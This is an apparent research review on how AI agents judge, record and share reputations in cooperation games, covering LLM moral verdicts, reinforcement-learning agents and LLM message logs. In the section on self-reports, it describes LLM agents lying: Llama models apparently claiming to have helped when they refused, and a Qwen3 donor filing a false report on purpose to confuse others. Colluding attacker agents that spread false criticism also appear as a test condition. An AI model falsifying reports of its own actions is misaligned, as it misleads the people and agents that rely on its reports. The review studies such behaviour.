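In most model families, the newer or larger model excused justified refusals more often, which moves its rule from image scoring towards simple standing. Part of this is general leniency, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also approved of more selfish refusals than their predecessors. But the gap in approval between justified and selfish refusals also grew, from 28 to 49 percentage points for GPT, from 13 to 48 for Claude and from 3 to 50 for Phi. These comparisons don't separate the effect of a model's age from that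 of its size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues excluded those answers, so the percentages for these two models cover only the cases they judged. Verdicts also depended on details that play no part in the theoretical rules. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit, average approval of refusing a bad recipient across all models was almost 40% lower than when the prompt left these details vague. Changing the gender or apparent regional origin of the names shifted approval by up to almost 10%.

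Every prompt gave the recipient's reputation as a label. A model that excuses a refusal when given this label might not excuse it if, like Vallinder and Hughes's agents, it had to infer the recipient's reputation from a chain of raw actions.

### Cooperation when everyone adopts a model's verdicts

To see how these rules would affect cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who all accept one model's verdicts. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people with good reputations. People tend to copy others who earn more, and 1% of the time they pick a strategy at random. Help is worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up. Attempts to help fail 1% of the time, and observers get 1% of reputations wrong.

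With public reputations, donors helped in about 96% of encounters when the rule was close to stern judging, 75% when it was close to simple standing, 51% when it was close to image scoring and 24% when it was close to shunning. In all four cases, the rule always approved of helping a good recipient and never of refusing to help one. Most models' rules fall between image scoring and simple standing, so the drift towards simple standing should raise cooperation. Only the rule of Llama 3.3 70B brought cooperation close to the maximum.

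The stability test that Glynatsi and colleagues derived helps explain why so few of the rules do well. When the benefit of help is five times its cost, a donor gains by helping a bad recipient if this raises the donor's chance of a good verdict by more than 20 percentage points. Under GPT-4o's rule, it raises the chance by 31 points, so donors do better by helping bad recipients than by refusing them. By this test, only the rules of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 make it worthwhile both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones.

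More rules would pass if help were less valuable. If the benefit were only three times the cost, the limit would rise to 33 points, and the rules of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2 would pass too. A good reputation would then be worth less, so donors would have less reason to earn one by helping defectors.

The ranking changed when reputations were private. Cooperation fell to nearly zero under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, because that rule is close to stern judging, under which disagreements spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule sustained moderate cooperation whether reputations were public or private, because it is close to image scoring and so hardly depends on opinions of the recipient. The drift towards simple standing therefore helps when a shared system stores reputations but does harm when each agent keeps its own.

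The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model, but different users' agents may run on different models. Suppose two observers agree that a recipient is bad and see a donor refuse to help. If one uses Llama 3.3 70B, the other uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, they will judge the donor differently about 74% of the time. Both saw the refusal correctly, so more accurate observation would not resolve the disagreement.

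### Asking a model to promote cooperation

One possible remedy is to tell the model what its verdicts are for. Pires and colleagues tested this on four models by adding one of four instructions to the prompts. In the most direct, they told the model that its verdict could affect other people's future choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation.

This instruction moved the rules towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70% to 44%. Its rule had passed the 20-point test before the instruction, when helping a bad recipient lowered the chance of a good verdict by 8 points, but afterwards helping one raised that chance by 43 points. The model evidently interpreted "maximise cooperation" as approving of each cooperative act, which weakens the threat that keeps donors cooperating. Image scoring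 is more robust when reputations are private, but the prompt didn't specify whether they were.

The other instructions had less predictable effects. When asked what it would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 excused 84% of justified refusals instead of 53%, while the other three models excused slightly fewer. When asked what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned nearly every donor, and its approval of donors who helped a good recipient dropped from 85% to 2%.

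### Newer models and larger groups

Newer models have since replaced all 21 of these. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the three-player public goods game. Each prompt included the player's own reputation, the number of co-players with good reputations, and whether the player had contributed. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. For each situation, the model judged 50 times whether the action was acceptable.

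Without further guidance, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring would. The researchers then tried two prompts. One summarised what the leading eight norms have in common. The other gave the models the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and added that withholding can be acceptable if it is meant to deter exploitation.

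Both made the models more willing to approve of withholding, especially when both co-players had bad reputations. When exactly one co-player had a bad reputation, the models approved of a good player's withholding in fewer than half of their answers, although stable cooperation in groups requires approval in that case. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are reluctant to endorse timely punishment and would be too forgiving as judges to prevent exploitation in the long run.

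A more sympathetic explanation may be that withholding a contribution when one co-player is bad also hurts the other, who has done nothing wrong. The models approved of withholding most readily when both co-players were bad and nobody innocent would be hurt. The prompt also described action X as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome, which makes it sound admirable even without the word "cooperate". The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would condemn a justified refusal in a donation game, where only the defector loses.

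Prompting seems to influence which rule a model applies. A request to maximise cooperation pushed older models towards image scoring, while a prompt explaining why refusing can be legitimate pushed newer models towards excusing refusals. The models and games differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but telling a model which refusals to excuse looks safer than giving it a goal and letting it infer the rule.

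### Learning to use a fixed rule

Simple reinforcement-learning agents start a game without the assumptions about helping that language models learn in training. They try actions and gradually favour those that have brought the most reward, so researchers can use them to test whether rewards alone would lead an agent to use reputations.

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten agents by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 10% of the time it acts at random. In every encounter, each agent decides whether to help the other, and its decision can depend on both agents' reputations. A central party updates these reputations by stern judging.

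The agents mostly learned to defect under this rule, although theory suggests that it should work well. When the benefit was five times the cost, they cooperated barely more than under a useless rule that gives everyone a bad reputation. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation in the same situation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learning agents reached only about 40% cooperation.

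Universal defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging, and learners easily reach it. Early in training, everyone acts more or less at random, so a good reputation doesn't reliably bring help, while defecting avoids the immediate loss of payoff from helping. As more agents defect, a good reputation brings even less help.

The labels also have no built-in meaning. Under stern judging, a population that helps agents labelled "bad" and refuses those labelled "good" can cooperate as well as one that does the opposite, provided everybody reads the labels the same way. Cooperation suffers if half the agents learn one reading and half learn the other.

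Anastassacos and colleagues got round these problems in two ways. First, they replaced some learners with fixed agents that always help agents with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. This makes a good reputation valuable from the start and settles what the labels mean. When fixed agents made up 20% of the population, the rest reliably learned to behave the same way. Second, they added to each agent's reward a share of what it would earn against a copy of itself. This favours cooperation but does not settle what the labels mean, and cooperation reached 75% at most. When they combined the two methods, 5% fixed agents were enough for cooperation to reach at least 90%.

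Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, had more success without such help. They trained 50 Q-learning agents, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority, on the one-way donation game. A donor saw the recipient's public reputation and whether the recipient belonged to its own group. The agents learned whom to help, but the researchers supplied the rule for updating reputations, which could differ for interactions within a group and between groups.

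Before training any agents, Smit and Santos worked out which combinations of rules and strategies would be stable. The most cooperative rules applied simple standing or stern judging to both kinds of dealings. If the majority always defected, no stable strategy let the minority cooperate even among themselves, but the majority could still cooperate among themselves when the minority always defected.

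A judgement rule can be stable once everyone follows it and still be hard for agents to learn. When the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, learning agents using stern judging or close variants came near the level theory predicts, which is about 97% cooperation at the 1% error rates used here. Agents often failed to reach that level under several other rules that should have worked just as well. When helping was less rewarding, even stern judging's success depended on how many agents began training already inclined to help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones.

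Stern judging did much better here than in the earlier experiment, possibly because the agents learned differently. Smit and Santos made each recipient credit any gift to its own latest action as a donor. This built in the idea that help received is a reward for help given, which agents in the earlier experiment had to discover through changes in their reputations.

### Learning to judge

Agents have a harder task if they must also invent the judgement rule. In a further experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players after each encounter. It saw their actions and reputations but earned nothing for judging well. With no outside help, the agents learned to defect and the labels became meaningless. When half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated 30% of the time. Adding the reward for doing well against a copy of oneself raised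 this rate to 80%.

The successful populations settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time, even though the judges could have taken the partner's reputation into account. Image scoring is probably easier to learn because a judge that looks only at the action doesn't need earlier judges to have labelled the partner correctly. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the result as a stable equilibrium, but image scoring gives agents no strict incentive to refuse defectors. Half the population could not change its behaviour, which may have hidden this weakness.

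*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes both the predefined rule and the fixed agents. Its method, LR2, places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent has two neural networks. It uses one to decide whether to cooperate, based on its own reputation and its neighbours'. It uses the other to give each neighbour a mark from 0 to 1, based on what the neighbours did and the assessments it has received itself. An agent's reputation is a running average of the marks its neighbours give it.

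The researchers used a new reward instead. An agent keeps a fixed part of its payoff, and the rest is multiplied by its reputation. A bad reputation therefore reduces a defector's reward even if nobody refuses to cooperate with it. Agents learning how to rate a neighbour also receive a penalty for disagreeing with other agents about it. A small penalty worked better than none or a large one.

The table shows how often agents cooperated after training. The payoffs correspond to a two-way donation game in which the benefit is either 11 or about 4.3 times the cost.

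| What agents had | Benefit 11 times the cost | Benefit 4.3 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations, as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations that also change rewards (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

Reputations alone were enough when the benefit of helping was much larger than the cost, but not in the harder game. In the earlier experiments too, a benefit of about ten times the cost produced at least some cooperation, while smaller benefits required additional support. The 98% for LR2 shows that changing the rewards works, but it is weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity because part of the punishment comes from the reward formula.

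Agents learned to judge each other mainly by their actions. Defectors' reputations stayed below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 in the hardest game shown. An agent had to choose one action for all four neighbours, so it couldn't refuse to cooperate with a defector without refusing everyone else. This gave agents little opportunity to learn to excuse a justified refusal. Neighbours also met repeatedly, and cooperators survived partly by forming clusters, neither of which agents can rely on when they deal with strangers.

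### Joining a population that already judges

*The Reciprocity Gradient*, by Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), instead places a single learner in a population whose members already follow fixed rules. A donor sees the recipient's reputation and gives any amount from 0 to 1. The recipient then issues a public report on the donor, also from 0 to 1, which becomes part of the donor's reputation. The learner has to work out both how much to give and what to report.

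Learning the value of a gift is difficult because it pays off only through several other agents. The gift affects the recipient's report, the report affects the learner's reputation, and the reputation affects what later donors give. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the eventual reward, which is mixed with the effects of many other actions. Lin and colleagues have the learner build models of how the others give and report, based on what it can observe. The learner then replays the game with these models and calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would alter each later step.

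Suppose the models predict that giving 0.1 more raises the next report by 0.1, the learner's reputation by 0.05 and the next donor's gift by 0.04. If the benefit is 10 and the cost is 1, the learner gives up 0.1 and gets back 0.4, so it should give more. If the others condemn helping a defector, then by the same calculation it should give a defector less. The method adds no rewards, but it relies on the population already having a rule worth learning.

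Against two partners that used stern judging, the learner came to help recipients with high reputations and refuse those with low ones. It earned 72% of the full-cooperation payoff when it could directly access its partners' rules. In populations of 5 to 30, learners that had to infer the rules from observation earned 93% to 95%. An agent can therefore learn from rewards alone to use second-order information, provided others already use it to decide whom to help.

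In the main test, one partner never gave, and the other gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were high. The learner earned 99% of the reference payoff. Its share fell to 79% when each agent could give to each of the others only once, which rules out direct reciprocity. The learner still chose whom to help, but it gave every donor the same report.

With repeated encounters, three standard learning methods earned between 69% and 80% of the reference payoff without learning to distinguish between partners. These percentages measure the learner's earnings, not how often agents cooperated, and at least one of the three methods gave almost nothing. LR2 also settled on giving almost nothing, though Ren and colleagues designed it for populations in which every agent is learning.

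Lin and colleagues also varied how many past reports counted towards a reputation. In this test, partners reported only how much a donor had given, a graded form of image scoring. The learner earned 4.36 out of a possible 4.5 when only the latest report counted, 4.29 when three did and 4.26 when all of them did. A shorter record seems to help slightly because a new gift changes the learner's reputation sooner. But the best response to these partners is to give to everybody, so the comparison doesn't show whether one report would be enough when agents must tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

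## Passing on judgements instead of records

A report in words can hold more than the single number that Lin and colleagues' agents sent. A witness might write that A refused B because B never helps anyone. Later donors then have both the action and its context, so they don't have to look up B's history or work out how to judge it. But they have to trust the witness, who may judge by a different rule, leave something out or lie.

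The witness may also have a personal interest. If only the donor and the recipient see what happened, the only witness to a justified refusal is the defector whom the donor refused.

### From witness to public log

Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents learn about one another from such reports. Each encounter in its donation game has four steps:

1. The donor, or "actor", reads its notes on its own past encounters and every message in a public log, then helps or refuses.
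2. The recipient, who is the witness, sees the action and picks one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism.
3. The witness writes a message about the donor in that tone, in fewer than 150 words. It stays in the log permanently.
4. Everyone else, the "audience", sees only the message.

The researchers told agents to maximise their own long-run payoff and did not tell them to cooperate. Because the log shows who wrote about whom, a reader who learns that A refused B can also look up earlier messages about B. The log can therefore supply second-order information even if no single message contains any.

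### Honest reports and credible threats

Zhu and colleagues argue that messages can sustain cooperation under the same condition as a fully public record, γ ≥ *c*/*b*. In their strategy, recipients truthfully report what donors did, and donors help anyone with no reported refusals. A recipient neither gains nor loses by lying, because the message only affects how others treat a donor whom the recipient will never meet again. The strategy therefore relies on recipients telling the truth when they are indifferent. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, for example if everyone ignores the log.

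They describe the cooperative equilibrium as subgame perfect, but their proof leaves out one case. Suppose a donor with a clean name meets a recipient whom someone has reported for refusing. The strategy tells the donor to refuse. The recipient then truthfully reports this refusal, and nobody helps the donor again. With the values in their experiments (*b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99), refusing is worth 0. If everyone else has a clean name, helping is worth

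(0.99 × 5 − 1) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 198,

so the donor should help the defector. Image scoring has the same problem. The strategy is still a Nash equilibrium, and readers could make the threat credible by applying simple standing to the log.

### Eight models with and without messages

In the donation-game experiment, nine agents running the same model had 36 encounters, one for each pair. Each agent was the donor four times, so the log never held more than four messages about anyone. The researchers told agents that the game would continue indefinitely, and ran the game five times for each model. The table shows how often donors helped, including in two later tests where witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1.

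| Model | No messages | Messages in words | One bit, no agreed meaning | One bit, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
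| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 43% | 77% |

Messages in words increased cooperation in all eight models. The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen3 are above 20 percentage points, so some of their runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. One would expect this split if both outcomes are equilibria and a group's early choices determine which one it reaches.

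Some models also responded to the incentives much as the theory predicts. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped 80% of the time and o4-mini helped 97% of the time. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at both values, so its cooperation is little evidence about the effect of reputation.

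The results vary with the game. In a two-way version with five agents, messages raised average cooperation from 12% to 65%, but Llama 4 Maverick reached only 17%.

### Information or coordination

Messages in words could help by telling donors more about their partners, or by making them expect that others will reward help and punish refusal. The one-bit tests partly separate these explanations. In one test, agents had no agreed meaning for the bit, while in the other, the researchers told everyone that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning.

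Agreeing on what the bit meant raised average cooperation from 43% to 77%, which closed about four fifths of the gap between cooperation using a bit with no agreed meaning and cooperation using messages in words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a bit can't fully replace words, since four models still cooperated less with the agreed bit than with words. But the remaining average gap of 9 percentage points is only about 1.5 standard errors, and none of the four models shows a clear difference on its own.

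One o4-mini donor explained that it refused to help because the one-bit signals had no agreed meaning, so it couldn't count on a good one bringing help later. The recipient then sent a 0, as the convention would have required, so the information was in the log. But the donor had no reason to expect others to act on it. The signals in Lin and colleagues' experiments had no preset meaning either, but the learner could work one out because the rest of the population already responded to them consistently.

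The bit tests don't rule out a role for context. An agreed bit is a judgement, so a witness could send a 1 for a justified refusal. Runs with nearly full cooperation also contain few defectors, so agents have few chances to refuse one.

The five sample messages that Zhu and colleagues print give no sign that witnesses used words this way. No witness mentions how the recipient had behaved earlier or excuses a refusal. One says that the donor has refused repeatedly, which summarises the donor's own record. Another urges future agents to withhold help from the donor until he reciprocates, which tells readers how to respond. Five hand-picked messages are a small sample, but the full logs would allow a better test. Researchers could find every refusal of someone with a bad reputation, then check how the witness described it and whether later donors held it against the person who refused.

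For now, the evidence favours coordination. The models may also have coordinated easily because they learned from human writing what praise and criticism imply, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

### False praise, false accusations and self-reports

Witnesses sometimes misreported actions without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent accused a donor who had helped. Average cooperation was high despite such errors.

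Zhu and colleagues also added hostile agents. In one test, a greedy agent always refused to help and never wrote messages. The others helped it less as it met more of them and their complaints accumulated. But this test avoids the problem of justified refusals, because only recipients write messages and the greedy agent wrote none when others refused it.

In a second test, two attackers always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Here too, refusing a defector did little extra damage to a donor's reputation, because attackers would criticise the donor anyway. Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents checked public reports against their own experience. But agents never met twice, so an agent could catch an attacker only if that attacker had refused it or lied about it.

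Neither test covers a liar who behaves well as a donor and so would be harder to detect. The tests also don't cover a group in which most witnesses collude, or one person posting under many names. ALIGN accepts messages only from agents that took part in the encounter, but an open registry may not be able to enforce that rule.

Letting donors report on themselves reduced cooperation more. Recipients still posted their own accounts, but average cooperation was 58%, down from 86% without self-reports. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped at least 94% of the time and nearly always told the truth. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2 and from 69% to zero with Qwen3.

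Llama helped 15% of the time, and 15% of its reports were truthful, which suggests that it claimed to have helped in every round. One Qwen3 donor expected the recipient to contradict its false report, but reasoned that conflicting accounts would leave later donors unsure. A system that accepts self-reports should at least label them as self-reports and show them beside the other party's account.

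### Reputations that change who meets whom

ALIGN's agents can't choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind LR2) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents can. Each agent keeps a private database with an entry for itself and one for each agent it has met or heard about. Each entry identifies the agent, the situation and the agent's role in it, and gives a verdict in words and a number from −1 to 1.

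After an encounter, an agent's language model rewrites the agent's entry on its partner, using the old entry and what just happened, and decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future encounters. If the partner's behaviour pleased or annoyed the agent, the agent may gossip about it to one other agent it chooses. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the speaker's reputation and how much past gossip seemed unreliable, and then updates its own entry. Gossip can lead a listener to cut a link but not to create one with a stranger.

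The researchers described half of the 20 agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. They used GPT-4o mini and did five runs in each of three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
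| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made little difference, so agents evidently learned most of what they needed from their own encounters. Because they could meet the same partner again, much of this may be direct reciprocity. Removing reputations did much more harm. (The paper says that cooperation then fell below 20%, but its figures show this only when gossip was removed too.)

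Choosing partners also makes justified refusals less important because, as in Roberts's model, an agent can avoid a defector without a refusal going on record. However, Ren and colleagues kept the network of links in all four conditions, so their experiment doesn't show how much partner choice contributed.

When witnesses can choose whether to speak, their choices also affect what the record contains. In the energy-saving setting, about 90% of gossip was positive, and the most-discussed agents had the best reputations. A newcomer there would hear a lot about cooperators and little about defectors, and might not be able to tell a defector from an agent nobody had met.

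### Gossip as averaged opinions

Gossip can also consist only of numbers. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents that each hold an opinion, from −1 to 1, of every other agent. A fixed rule turns each observed action into a good or bad mark, which the observer blends into its previous opinion. Agents then replace their opinions with the average among neighbours within a set distance. This averaging rule is the DeGroot model, a standard description of how people's opinions converge.

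Averaging hides how much evidence supports an opinion. If one of five neighbours has seen a defection and holds an opinion of −1, while the others know nothing and hold 0, all five end up at −0.2. A reader can't distinguish this from five mildly unfavourable first-hand opinions. The model also assumes that agents share their opinions honestly.

In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents in randomly drawn groups of five, agents cooperated about 95% of the time regardless of how far gossip travelled. Without reputations, they consistently defected. But removing reputations also removed part of the agents' reward, because Wu and Silva add each agent's reputation to its payoff in every round. Defecting gains an agent 1 point, but among cooperators it eventually lowers the reputation bonus from +1 to −1, a loss of 2 points, so agents do better by cooperating even if nobody treats defectors differently.

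The reward may also explain why it hardly mattered how far gossip spread. Wu and Silva calculate the bonus from the average opinion across the whole population, and pooling everyone's opinions leaves that average unchanged.

How widely gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that stop growing back once a patch is picked bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from play for a while. Agents earned more than 110 on average with reputations and about 50 without them. Wider gossip raised earnings and made harvesting more sustainable, but sharing opinions across the whole population made earnings less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that once everybody knows who has a bad reputation, those agents may be hit so often that they struggle to recover.

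Harvest's rule makes an explicit exception for justified punishment, unlike the messages in ALIGN. Firing at an agent in good standing earns a bad mark, while firing at one with a negative reputation does not. Wu and Silva report no comparison with a version of the rule that lacks this exception, so its effect is unknown.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn the steps that Wu and Silva set in advance. Ten agents in a fixed network hold private scores from −1 to 1, which start at 0 and have no preset meaning. Each agent combines its scores with its neighbours', chooses an action, and then revises its score for its current partner using the pair's last two encounters.

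Agents learn all three steps from game payoffs, with no bonus for a good reputation. Song and colleagues report that cooperation and a shared way of scoring emerged together when every agent was learning. However, training also encouraged coordination by penalising agents for straying from their neighbours' average opinion.

### What each kind of trace keeps

These systems pass on very different things, and each asks the reader to trust someone different.

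| Trace | What it keeps | What it loses | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | How consistently the partner has helped | Whether refusals were justified | Whoever records the actions |
| A chain of actions | Context for the partner's latest action | The partner's earlier actions, and anything before the chain begins | Whoever records the actions and links them to the right people |
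| A score | The overall balance of good and bad marks | The order of events and, usually, the amount of evidence | The recorder and whoever chose the scoring rule |
| A label | A current verdict that can reflect a long history | The actions behind the verdict | Whoever assigns the labels, including the earlier ones they depend on |
| A message | Whatever the witness thought relevant, and perhaps advice on how to respond | Whatever the witness left out | The witness |

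Raw actions require the least trust in others' judgement, but readers still have to agree on a rule for judging them. Labels and scores can be based on one rule for everybody, although the private scores in the last two systems can still differ between agents. Messages are the most flexible, but witnesses may use the same words for different standards.

A system can combine these formats. For instance, it could automatically record the action and the recipient's label, and let the witness add a comment. Readers could then check a complaint about a refusal against the complainant's label.

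Such a label would matter more as the log grows. ALIGN currently puts the whole log in every prompt, which won't work for large populations, so Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages relevant to the current partner. If only messages about partner A were retrieved, a donor would see B's complaint about A's refusal but not the earlier complaints about B, and so would lack second-order information that is still in the log.
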